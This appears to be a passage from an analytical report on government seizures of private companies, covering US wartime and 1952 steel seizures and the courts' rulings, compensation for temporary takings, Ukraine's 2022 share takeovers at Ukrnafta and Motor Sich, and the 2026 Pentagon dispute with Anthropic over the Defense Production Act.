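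The Army took possession of the plant on 31 October 1941 and made a change of management a condition of returning it. The directors dismissed the president and vice-president. Time magazine reported that the government had never before in the defence programme removed a firm's managers because of a labour dispute, and that some feared this would set a dangerous precedent. The Army and Navy also paid the company in advance for some of its work, and its main bank gave it better terms. The new president signed a union contract on 26 December, and the Army left three days later.

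The change of management settled the labour dispute, but within three months the company was behind on its deliveries again. Fairchild and Grossman report that production improved only when the former managers regained control in April 1942. This is only one small company, and wartime shortages may have contributed to the delays, but the case suggests that the managers who had handled the union badly knew how to run the factory.

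The Army arrived at S. A. Woods's shell plant in August 1942, after the company had refused to obey a War Labor Board order on union membership, arbitration and changes to production rates. The plant was in full production at the time. The company's president and vice-president owned a controlling interest, so the Army could not persuade the directors to replace them.

Army lawyers doubted that the government could require people on a federal payroll to join a union, or use federal money to pay a backdated wage rise. The War Department therefore hired another private firm, the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery. Murray ran the Woods plants as the government's agent and agreed to sign a union contract on the Board's terms.

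This worked, but the government then found it hard to leave. The Army's Ordnance Department could eventually buy all the shells it needed elsewhere for less, and it proposed several times to end the contract. But Woods also made woodworking machinery, which the lumber industry badly needed, and Murray was reluctant to keep making it without the more profitable shell orders. The War Department's labour officials also thought closing the machinery plant would damage the government's labour policy. The Ordnance Department had to keep ordering shells until after Germany surrendered. The government kept the plants until August 1945 and never used this method again.

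The Navy's 1942 takeover of Brewster Aeronautical is a better test of whether new managers can improve production, because Brewster's new directors and officers had to speed up a factory that was already late with its aircraft, whereas Murray had taken over one that was working well. The order also directed other federal agencies to provide staff and other help.

### Output, investment and relations afterwards

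Fairchild and Grossman call seizure "an unqualified success" as an emergency method of maintaining production, but say it was effective at enforcing labour policy only while it lasted. Although they were writing an official Army history, they describe the War Department's failures and its reluctance to take on many of the seizures.

| Property | Period of control | Who had refused to comply | Effect on production |
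|---|---|---|---|
| Air Associates | October–December 1941 | Management | Normal soon after the seizure, late again within three months of its end |
| S. A. Woods | August 1942–August 1945 | Management | Already in full production |
| Salem tanneries | A few weeks from November 1943 | Breakaway union | 82 per cent of workers returned on reopening |
| Montgomery Ward, second seizure | December 1944–October 1945 | Management | Mainly a retailer |

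The evidence that the seizures succeeded is mostly that people returned to work. That is a reasonable test when a strike is the only problem, but it does not show whether the Army ran a factory well. The government also pressured workers in other ways, so their return was not due to seizure alone. In 1941, Roosevelt threatened to draft aircraft workers who left their jobs. After the Navy took over machine shops in San Francisco, officials refused extra petrol rations to union members who would not work overtime.

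Business leaders were hostile to the policy because it threatened their authority. The historian Mark Wilson emphasises this hostility in *Destructive Creation* (2016), his study of American business in the war. It was strongest where the government sided with a union. The Navy seized the Federal Shipbuilding yard in 1941 after a dispute over union security rather than pay, and Time's *Navy Moves In* reported that the workers cheered while the managers stepped aside. Wilson's emphasis is compatible with Fairchild and Grossman's verdict, because a seizure could restore production and still leave the owner convinced that the government had imposed a union on him.

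Labour relations improved at some plants. The Salem tanneries had no strikes after the Army withdrew, although both sides protested when the Board ruled on their dispute in January 1944. The Board ordered the tanneries to reinstate the two workers whose dismissal had set off the earlier strike.

Seizures left behind much less investment than railroad control had. Most were too short for the government to plan new plant, and in a labour dispute it had no particular reason to. Willcox and Landis warned that a temporary administrator would find it hard to make wise long-term decisions. They suggested limiting him to decisions needed for current operations, but were unsure whether anyone could write such a limit into law. The limit would let him repair a machine but not commit the owner to a new factory.

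Ross's popular account links seizure to a lack of investment afterwards. Ross argues that Avery became so suspicious of the government that he hoarded cash while the rival retailer Sears expanded, and that Montgomery Ward never recovered. The seizures may have hardened Avery's views, but he had defied the government before the first one. His caution with the company's money could have had the same cause as his quarrel with the War Labor Board.

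## The steel seizure of 1952 and the limits set by the courts

On 8 April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. The courts had upheld the takeover of the telephones in 1919 and the second seizure of Montgomery Ward in 1945, but this time they returned the property to its owners.

### A wage dispute during the Korean War

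The United Steelworkers' contracts with the steel companies expired on 31 December 1951. The two sides disagreed on more than 100 issues, including wages and the union shop, a rule that all employees must join the union. On 22 December Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which administered the government's wage controls and could recommend terms for a settlement but not impose them. The union postponed its strike while the Board held hearings.

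According to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Wage Stabilization Board reported on 20 March, and the union accepted its terms but the companies rejected them. Truman could probably have avoided a strike by letting the companies raise their prices, but he thought the increase they wanted was exorbitant and would wreck his programme against inflation. The union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

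Truman signed the seizure order a few hours before the steelworkers' strike was due to begin. American troops had been fighting in Korea for almost two years, though Congress had not declared war. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, swore that 84 per cent of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military equipment. Other officials said there were no appreciable stocks to draw on.

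The Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, took possession of the mills and made the companies' presidents operating managers for the United States, much as Ickes had done with coal company officers in 1943. Managers could still collect and spend money in their companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends and interest, but Sawyer could overrule them on any of this. He could also set wages and working conditions, a power the wartime Act of 1943 had not given the seizing department. The companies therefore had reason to fear that he would grant the raise they had refused, while price controls kept them from passing on the cost.

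The next morning Truman told Congress that he found government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and that Congress could choose another course. He wrote again on 21 April. Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

### The court challenge and the strike

The companies obeyed Sawyer under protest and sued him. In the district court, the government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, relied on the President's inherent powers rather than any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judge Pine rejected the argument and, on 30 April, ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended the order the same day, so Sawyer kept control while the Supreme Court considered the case.

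The government also argued that the companies did not need an injunction, because they could claim compensation later if the seizure proved unlawful. Justice Black, who wrote the opinion of the Court, replied that much of the harm would be difficult to measure and that earlier cases cast doubt on whether an owner could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. The government owes compensation for what its officers take with proper authority, so an owner who proved a seizure unlawful might lose the claim to compensation. Justice Douglas reasoned that because only Congress can raise the money to pay for a seizure, only Congress can authorise one or make it lawful afterwards.

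The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black held that the President's power had to come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. The President's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production, and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not allow him to make the law himself. Black had no doubt that Congress could have authorised the seizure.

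The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days, about as long as the seizure had lasted. The settlement in late July gave them a raise and allowed the companies to charge more for steel.

### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but he thought a President's powers depended on what Congress had done about the same subject. He described three situations:

- If Congress has authorised the President's action, expressly or by implication, his power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate to him.
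- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President can rely only on his own authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- If the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its weakest. He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

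The steel seizure fell outside the first category because the government admitted that no statute authorised it. Jackson ruled out the second because Congress had already set other procedures for supplying the government and for dealing with national strikes. That left the third, where Truman would have needed to show that Congress had no power to control the seizure of strikebound factories.

Congress's 1947 decision not to authorize seizures was central to this reasoning. While debating the Taft–Hartley Act, which governs labour disputes, the House of Representatives rejected by more than three to one a proposal to let the President seize plants when a strike threatened public health or security. Congress instead let him appoint a board of inquiry and ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days, after which he had to report to Congress. Senator Robert Taft explained that if seizure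 were a routine remedy, whichever side expected better treatment from the government would stop bargaining seriously. He preferred that Congress pass a special law in an actual emergency.

Justice Frankfurter treated this refusal as equivalent to a written prohibition. He also counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorised seizures, always with limits on their purpose, duration or procedure. Without the 1947 refusal, Truman could have argued much more plausibly that Congress had left the question open.

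The Court ruled against the seizure by six votes to three, but the justices in the majority disagreed about the limits of presidential power. Only Justices Black and Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution, according to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com. Clark thought that the President's power could grow with the gravity of an emergency if Congress had provided no procedure. Burton left open what the President could do if an invasion were imminent. Frankfurter declined to decide whether a President could seize property for a short, fixed period that would end automatically unless Congress approved.

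### The unused power in section 18

Clark voted against Truman partly because a lawful route to seizure had been available. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the President could place a compulsory order for goods that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed. He had to tell the company that he was using the Act. If the company then refused or failed to deliver on time, he could take immediate possession of the plant.

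Earlier seizure laws had covered only a refusal. Clark called the 1948 wording significantly broader, and it would presumably cover a company that wanted to deliver but could not because of a strike. The government could have ordered armour plate on 1 April for delivery on the 10th. If the strike had begun on the 9th and the company had missed the delivery date, Truman could have seized the mill the next day.

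Clark did not think speed was an obstacle. In September 1918 the War Department had served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling and Stamping Company and seized its plant the same day. The government also did not have to order a mill's entire output before seizing the mill. The government's lawyers never explained why Truman had not used section 18. He may have avoided it because he wanted to keep the whole industry running, including civilian production, and section 18 required separate orders for military or atomic goods.

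If Truman had followed the procedure, he would have been in Jackson's first category, with what Jackson called "the strongest of presumptions" in his favour. The companies might still have disputed whether the orders were genuine or the delivery dates reasonable, but their case would have been much weaker.

### The dissent and earlier seizures

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Reed and Minton, thought Truman had acted as earlier presidents had in emergencies. Lincoln had seized the railway and telegraph lines to Washington without a statute, and Congress had confirmed the power months later. In 1943 a senator proposed a clause to validate Roosevelt's seizure of the coal mines. Supporters of the seizure objected that this would imply the seizure needed validating, and the Senate rejected the clause.

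Vinson's dissent also pointed out that Jackson and the steel companies' lawyer, John W. Davis, had earlier argued for presidential power. As Attorney General in 1941, Jackson had defended the seizure of North American Aviation as an exercise of the President's combined powers. Davis had helped write a 1914 government brief defending President Taft's withdrawal of oil lands from sale, although Congress had opened them to buyers. The Supreme Court had ruled for the government in that case.

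Jackson replied that North American had binding defence contracts with the government, that its owners had all but consented to the seizure, and that pickets were keeping workers from government-owned machinery. He added that his earlier advocacy should not bind him as a judge. Frankfurter pointed out that presidents had withdrawn public land 252 times over 80 years but had made only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all under Roosevelt between June and December 1941.

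The majority was more convincing on this point, since most of the seizures on Vinson's list rested on a statute or took place during a declared war. Vinson made a stronger practical argument, that Truman had only preserved the existing situation until Congress could act and had promised to accept its decision. But if Congress's silence were enough to authorize a seizure, a less cooperative President could keep an industry until both houses passed a law to stop him, which he could veto.

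### What the owners are owed for a temporary taking

Even if the seizure of the steel mills had been lawful, the government would have owed just compensation. The Supreme Court had developed the rules for temporary takings in three cases between 1945 and 1951.

*United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945) concerned a Chicago warehouse that General Motors had leased for 20 years and fitted out to store car parts. In June 1942 the government took about 93,000 square feet of it for a year, and the company had to clear the space in 11 days. A jury awarded General Motors $38,597.86, based on the normal rent for an empty building. The company offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, and it still owed its landlord about $40,000. Together, these costs were roughly three times the award.

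The U.S. Supreme Court held that the jury should have asked what a long-term tenant would charge someone who wanted the building for a short time. That price would reflect the cost of moving out, so General Motors could use its moving expenses as evidence of the price but could not recover them separately. The government also had to pay separately for fixtures it destroyed or damaged, but not for lost goodwill or harm to the company's business. The Court feared that the jury's measure would let the government avoid full compensation by taking property for short periods and leaving the owner with a useless remainder.

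The U.S. Supreme Court case *Kimball Laundry Co v United States* (1949) mainly concerned goodwill. In November 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, for a term it could renew every year. The company lost the use of its plant and, it said, the customers it had built up. By five votes to four, according to OpenJurist, the justices allowed it to seek payment for its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its hold on those customers' business. It could use evidence such as past earnings and spending on winning customers, but the award could not exceed the value of temporary control of the trade routes.

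The Court refused to measure the loss by comparing the property's market value at the beginning and end of the occupation. Under that method, the owner of a laundry worth $200,000 on both dates would receive nothing for the years without it. The justices also upheld the jury's separate awards for rent and for damage beyond ordinary wear.

In *Pewee* (1951), Justice Black's rule that the government bears operating losses won only four votes, so it did not become binding law. The rule might have entitled the company to its whole loss, but Pewee had not appealed against the smaller award. Justice Reed, who would have held the government liable only for losses its own acts caused, objected that Black's rule would force the government to subsidise businesses that had been losing money for years. He cited a 1920s decision in which the Supreme Court awarded the Marion & Rye Valley Railway nothing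 because federal control had not cost the company anything.

These approaches can give very different results, as a hypothetical steel mill shows. The government runs the mill for two months, and a temporary operator would pay $30,000 a month to use it. Officials overwork a furnace, causing $80,000 of damage beyond ordinary wear. They also order a raise that costs $50,000 a month. Because demand is weak, the mill would have lost $20,000 a month even without the raise. With the raise, its operating loss for the two months is $140,000. The company pays all the bills and then claims compensation.

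| Item | Black's approach | Reed's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for two months | $60,000 | Probably nothing |
| Damage to the furnace | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Loss caused by the raise | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss that would have happened anyway | $40,000 | Nothing |
| Total | $280,000 | $180,000 |

Reed would probably have allowed no rent because the owner would otherwise have been running the mill at a loss. The dissenters in *Pewee* would also have considered the cost of a longer strike. The owner's operating loss and the furnace damage came to $220,000. If a strike would have cost him $250,000, the seizure left him $30,000 better off, and on that reasoning he might receive nothing. The cost of the strike would be the largest figure in the calculation and also the least certain, because nobody can observe a strike that the government prevented.

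An owner has a claim to compensation only if the government has taken the property. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, and the U.S. Supreme Court later held that the order was not a taking and required no compensation. A company that officials shut down may therefore receive less than one they seize and operate.

### What eight weeks can show

The steel seizure provides almost no evidence about how government operation affects investment. Large additions to a steel mill take much longer than eight weeks to plan and build, and Truman left ordinary spending to the companies. Even before the Korean War, mills working at full capacity had been unable to meet civilian demand, and Congress was encouraging companies to expand. Any change in construction during 1952 could have come from that policy, price controls or the strike. Annual accounts can't isolate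 the seizure's effect, because they combine eight weeks under Sawyer with more than seven weeks of idle mills.

The seizure provides a little more evidence about management. Sawyer could take over most of a major industry overnight because he used its existing managers, who followed his orders while their companies sued him. But they received few unwelcome orders during the seizure, so it did not test whether they would carry out a policy that seriously hurt their shareholders. It also did not test whether government officials could run a steel mill.

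The seizure is better evidence about bargaining. Vinson acknowledged that it had not settled the dispute, and the strike that followed is consistent with Taft's warning. Both sides had a reason to wait, because the union could hope that Sawyer would impose the Board's terms and the companies could hope that the courts would stop him. But they had already failed to agree in more than three months of negotiation before the seizure, and might have done no better without it.

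## Ukrainian companies taken over under martial law since 2022

In November 2022, more than eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion began, the Ukrainian government took private owners' shares in five industrial companies. The state became the legal owner of the shares, so this was nationalisation, though perhaps only for the war. Truman's seizure of the steel mills did not go as far, because the shareholders kept their ownership. The Ukrainian government said it might return the shares after martial law or pay for them instead. It still held them in November 2026.

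### The decision of November 2022

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his military command decided on the takeovers on 5 November. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Assets of strategically important enterprises have been alienated into state ownership* (2022) cites "military necessity" under a 2012 law on the forced alienation of property. The shares became military property under the Ministry of Defence. The next day, the securities commission ordered that the shares in two of the companies be secured, Safronova (2022) reported for Bloomberg.

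According to Interfax's *Ukraine expropriates Ukrnafta, Ukrtatnafta and Motor Sich shares*, the government said the armed forces and the power sector depended on what these companies made. It promised to give more state orders to the ones that were working and to restart the others.

| Company | Business | Main private owners | Position before the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrnafta | Oil and gas production, filling stations | Privat group of Ihor Kolomoisky and Hennadiy Bogolyubov, about 42 per cent | State company Naftogaz already held a majority |
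| Ukrtatnafta | Oil refining | Privat group, a majority | Naftogaz held a minority |
| Motor Sich | Aircraft engines | Its president, Vyacheslav Boguslayev, then a Chinese group led by Skyrizon | Shares frozen since 2018, Boguslayev recently arrested |
| AvtoKrAZ | Trucks | Kostyantyn Zhevago | Bankruptcy proceedings |
| Zaporizhtransformator | Transformers | Kostyantyn Grigorishin | Bankruptcy proceedings |

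Ministers disagreed about what to call the takeover. The defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, told reporters not to call it nationalisation, because seizing property under martial law was legally different. The prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the same day that the shares "have been nationalized", according to the transport news site CFTS. The promise to return the shares or pay for them supported Reznikov's distinction, but the state had acquired the shares outright.

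According to UkraineInvest's *Forced Alienation of Property*, a summary by the government's investment office, the constitution allows forced alienation during martial law if the state reimburses the full value. The state should pay in advance, or later if that is impossible. After martial law, a former owner can sue to recover his property if it still exists. If he wins, he repays his compensation minus a reasonable fee for the state's use of the property. For example, an owner who had received 10 billion hryvnias (UAH) for his shares would repay UAH 8 billion to recover them if the fee were UAH 2 billion.

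Ukraine also has a procedure that leaves the owner with title. When a court freezes shares in a criminal case, a state agency can put them under outside management. This is closer to the operational control in the American and British cases. In July 2026 the government gave Ukrnafta the management of a frozen 10 per cent stake in a private gas producer, "not into ownership, but into management", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet transfers seized stake in Ukrnaftoburinnia to Ukrnafta management*. The government had already tried this approach at Motor Sich, where a court froze all the shares. The security service (SBU) statement *Court seizes property and 100% of shares of JSC Motor Sich* announced the transfer of the property to the agency.

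### New boards and managers

The Ministry of Defence appointed new supervisory boards at all five companies, jointly with Naftogaz at the two oil companies, and told the boards to choose the managers. Truman and Roosevelt had mostly kept existing managers.

The change of control at Ukrnafta mattered more than the change in shareholdings. Naftogaz already held a majority of the shares, but Kolomoisky's group had exercised much of the corporate control, according to Delo.ua's *"Укрнафта" звітує про 99 млрд грн обороту за 2025 рік*. Investigators allege that an organised group cost the company about UAH 3 billion through fictitious contracts and other schemes in 2013–2014. If they are right, new managers could have improved the accounts simply by stopping such losses.

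Serhii Koretskyi ran Ukrnafta after the takeover. Ukrainian News Agency reported that Naftogaz's supervisory board elected him to head the parent group in April 2025. Bohdan Kukura became head of Ukrnafta that December after winning an open competition, according to 24 Kanal's *Коломойский проиграл*.

### Profit, prices and drilling at Ukrnafta

Ukrnafta's net profit rose from UAH 2.4 billion in 2021 to UAH 23.6 billion (about $600 million) in 2023, the first full year under its new managers. Interfax's *Ukrnafta earns $0.6 bln net profit in 2023, tenfold increase versus 2021* adds that the company released no figure for 2022. The comparison therefore covers both the invasion and the takeover. Koretskyi said the result showed that public administration "can and should be effective".

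Oil prices and the exchange rate explain part of this increase. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $71 a barrel in 2021 and $82 in 2023, while the hryvnia lost about a quarter of its value against the dollar. Together these raised the price of a barrel in hryvnias by more than half. If Ukrnafta sold its 2023 output of 1.41 million tonnes, or about 10 million barrels, at Brent prices, this would have added roughly UAH 11 billion before royalties and taxes, about half of the UAH 21 billion rise in profit. Better management may account for some of the rest, but so may fuel retailing and changes in costs.

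In 2024 Ukrnafta's net profit fell by almost a third, to UAH 16.4 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian oil company Ukrnafta reports UAH 16.38 bln in net profit* (2025). The price of oil in hryvnias did not fall that year, so something else must have reduced profit. Koretskyi gave one likely reason in Interfax's *Ukrnafta earns UAH 40 bln in net profit* (2024), where he called the oil results unimpressive and said that losses had reached a record 25 per cent of daily production.

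The drilling figures are better evidence of what the managers changed. Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukrnafta ups oil production by 4% in 2025* gives most of the numbers below.

| Year | New wells | Metres drilled by the company's own crews | Oil output, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 6,188 | 1.410 |
| 2024 | 10 | 11,082 | 1.418 |
| 2025 | 25 | 18,994 | about 1.47 |

Ukrnafta says it drilled only one or two wells a year before 2023. It also says that the 25 wells it drilled in 2025 equalled its total for 2015–2022, which would be about three a year. By either figure, drilling increased sharply, and it increased most in 2025, when world oil prices were lower than in 2024. The company also carried out its first three-dimensional seismic surveys in ten years, according to Energy Map's *Ukrnafta received 40 billion in profit for two years of state management* (2024).

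Ukrnafta's oil output rose much less than its drilling, by 0.6 per cent in 2024 and 3.8 per cent in 2025. This may still be a good result, since old wells yield less each year and Russian attacks stopped others. Fixygen's *«Укрнафта» планує завершити буріння 15 свердловин у 2026 році* (2026) reports that the company lost about 150,000 tonnes of oil in the first half of 2026, some burned and some never pumped. By comparison, its output grew by about 53,000 tonnes in all of 2025.

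The attacks also changed how the company spent its money. In 2026 Kukura set aside more than UAH 2.5 billion in additional funds to protect production sites, partly by building underground, and planned 15 wells instead of 25. He paused upgrades to filling stations in the east but continued them in the west. Capital spending can therefore remain high while adding little to future output.

War damage can turn a state company's profit into a loss. Ukrgazvydobuvannya, Naftogaz's gas-producing subsidiary, earned UAH 20.9 billion in 2024 but lost UAH 2.2 billion in 2025, when Russia systematically attacked its sites, according to Delo.ua's *Дохід "Нафтогаза" впав до п'ятирічного мінімуму, а "Укргазвидобування" вперше пішло в мінус*.

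### Taxes and the growth of the fuel business

Ukrnafta's officials prefer to measure its success by how much it pays the state. The company paid UAH 28.8 billion in taxes, fees and customs payments in 2025 and UAH 38.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 69 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fixygen's *Податкові надходження від «Укрнафти» за 9 місяців перевищили 38 млрд грн* (2026).

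These payments are a poor measure of how well the company produces oil. Ukrnafta took over management of the Glusco filling stations in 2024, bought Shell's Ukrainian network in 2025 and now runs about 650 stations. In the first quarter of 2026 it sold 49 per cent more petrol and diesel than a year earlier, while its oil and gas production was unchanged, Interfax-Ukraine reported. A company that imports and sells more fuel pays more tax on it, but another company supplying the same drivers would have paid much of the same tax. Market conditions probably also increased the payments. Norway's Equinor saw its second-quarter profit rise 3.7-fold in 2026 with only 3 per cent more output, according to Fixygen.

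The officials' tax totals are also inconsistent. In November 2024 Koretskyi said the company had paid almost UAH 80 billion in taxes and fees in two years. Ukrnafta later put the total for three years at UAH 81.4 billion, including UAH 28.6 billion for 2025, which leaves only about UAH 53 billion for the first two. In May 2026 Kukura put the tax total at more than UAH 106 billion in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrnafta pays almost UAH 9 bln in taxes in Q1 2026* (2026), which matches the company's other figures only if it includes dividends. Auditors have approved the annual accounts, so these discrepancies concern public statements rather than the reported profits.

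### Motor Sich and military orders

Much less is public about Motor Sich, because its output and orders are military matters. Even published profits would be hard to interpret, because the state both owns the shares and orders military equipment. For example, if an engine cost UAH 80 million to make, the company would earn UAH 20 million at a state price of UAH 100 million, but only UAH 5 million at a price of UAH 85 million. The managers would have done equally well in both cases. Savage made a similar point about the British railways, whose wartime surplus came partly from the government's own payments for military traffic.

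A longer production run could also reduce the cost of each engine without any improvement in management. Judging the new managers would require data on the number of engines delivered, their cost, their failure rate and the damage from Russian attacks. At the two bankrupt companies, AvtoKrAZ and Zaporizhtransformator, any production might look like progress, but the old owners' failure does not show what a solvent private owner would have achieved with the same military orders.

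### The former owners in court

Ukrainian courts have so far upheld the takeover. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected an appeal by Relix Services, a former holder of Ukrtatnafta shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Supreme Court confirms legality of forced alienation of Ukrtatnafta shares* (2025). Energy Map's *The court sided with the state in the Ukrtatnafta case* (2025) reports that the court found the state had followed the 2012 law and acted on a decision by the military command.

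The Supreme Court of Ukraine's *Огляд судової практики Верховного Суду у спорах, пов`язаних з реквізицією* (2025), a review of its rulings on requisitioned property, also reports that owners who lost shares through forced alienation can't challenge decisions the new shareholders make at general meetings, and that a lawsuit to annul the act of alienation is the wrong remedy. Former owners therefore have no say in how the state runs the companies and must concentrate on payment or the eventual return of their shares.

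Companies linked to Kolomoisky, which had held more than 40 per cent of Ukrnafta, have also lost an international arbitration case that predates the 2022 takeover. They began the case in 2015 and claimed more than $6 billion. The tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the companies had not made an investment that the Energy Charter Treaty protected. Sweden's Supreme Court let that ruling stand in November 2025, and the companies owe Ukraine more than $22 million in costs, according to RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state agency quoting Ukraine's justice ministry.

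Valuation may be harder to settle than legality. Owners of cars the army has taken under the same law have already had trouble, according to Sud.ua's *Авто, изъятое на нужды ВСУ, невозможно вернуть до конца войны*. Official valuations are often 30–50 per cent below the market price, and payment usually takes 8 to 14 months. A used car has a market price, but shares in a bombed oil company have hardly any buyers, and their value depends on the estimated risk of further attacks. Kolomoisky could argue for the company's peacetime value, and the government for its value in November 2022.

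Ukrnafta's treatment of its remaining small shareholders has also drawn criticism. One of them sued for about UAH 2 million as his share of the 2021 profit, which the shareholders' meeting had not distributed in time. The company replied that it owed nothing without a decision by the meeting. Serhii Derkach, a lawyer writing in Ekonomichna Pravda's *Акціонери не зібралися. Хто забере прибуток?*, objected that the state is a shareholder, collects dividends for its budget and also writes the rules for distributing profits. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that such a company must pay all its shareholders in proportion to their holdings, even if the meeting makes no decision. Derkach welcomed this protection but warned that a company could have to pay out almost all its profit, leaving little to invest.

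### An end date tied to martial law

Nobody knows when the state will have to return the shares or pay for them, because martial law has no fixed end and parliament renews it for about 90 days at a time. The US Federal Control Act at least limited federal control of the railroads to 21 months after ratification of a peace treaty. In Ukraine, even after martial law ends, the state can spread deferred payments over five budget periods, and owners who want their property back must go to court.

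The right to sue for return also lets former owners choose between their shares and compensation, which is expensive for the state. Suppose the state values a stake at UAH 10 billion when taking it over. If the stake is worth UAH 15 billion after the war, the owner has good reason to sue for the shares, and the state might have to give up the gain. If it is worth UAH 4 billion, the owner can take the UAH 10 billion instead, and the state would bear the loss.

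The fee for using the shares could itself be large. Ukrnafta paid the state UAH 15.3 billion in dividends over three years. If all of this went to the combined state holding of about 92 per cent, about UAH 7 billion came from the shares that had belonged to the Privat group. If the former owners win those shares back, they will probably claim at least that much.

Lenders and business partners don't know who will own a large part of these companies in five years, or managers who will judge their decisions. If the Privat group recovers its stake in Ukrnafta, it will own part of a much larger fuel retailer whose expansion it never approved.

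Ukrnafta has invested more under state control, although a temporary operator would be expected to avoid long-term projects. The likeliest explanation is that state-owned Naftogaz will keep its majority even if the other shares are returned, so the state can expect at least half the benefit from any new well. Motor Sich would be a fairer test of how temporary operators invest, because the state had no majority stake there before the takeover, but its investment figures are not public.

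Russia's "temporary management" of foreign-owned companies leaves title with the owners, so it is legally closer to operational control. Under Decree 302, which President Vladimir Putin signed in April 2023, a federal agency can exercise an owner's rights over the property but cannot sell it. In July 2023, Putin applied the decree to the brewer Baltika, about three weeks after its Danish owner, Carlsberg, had agreed to sell it. Taimuraz Bolloev, who had run Baltika until 2004, returned as its head. That November, the authorities arrested two of its senior managers during a dispute with Carlsberg over brand rights. Carlsberg kept its title but could not sell Baltika until the Russian government allowed it. Putin ended the temporary management in December 2024, and Carlsberg sold Baltika to a company owned by two Baltika employees for about $320 million.

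## Legal authority and compensation in a takeover of an AI developer

By November 2026 the US government had not taken over any frontier AI developer, but it had threatened one with legal compulsion. In February the Pentagon told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

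In July 2025 Anthropic and three other AI companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon at first accepted these limits. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) traces the conflict to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

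On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Act to obtain its software without the company's consent. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

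Anthropic refused, arguing that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and said that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. He did not use the Defense Production Act. The Treasury, State and Health departments confirmed that they had complied with Trump's order, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

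Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. It has won one and so far lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order and the first designation in March. On 27 August she permanently blocked that designation and the ban on contractors, finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that her ruling left the military free to choose another supplier.

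On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The same reasoning could support an argument for a takeover, because every developer has that kind of influence over its models.

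Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the court still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Civilian agencies can still buy it, and since 27 October they have had a 40 per cent discount (BusinessToday, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*).

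Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, so a $200 million contract was a small loss. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in other business, but no court has established that figure.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

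A priority order under Title I of the Act would have given the Pentagon priority over Anthropic's other customers for the same service they buy. That power is well established, but it would not have helped, because the Pentagon already had enough access to Claude and wanted different terms.

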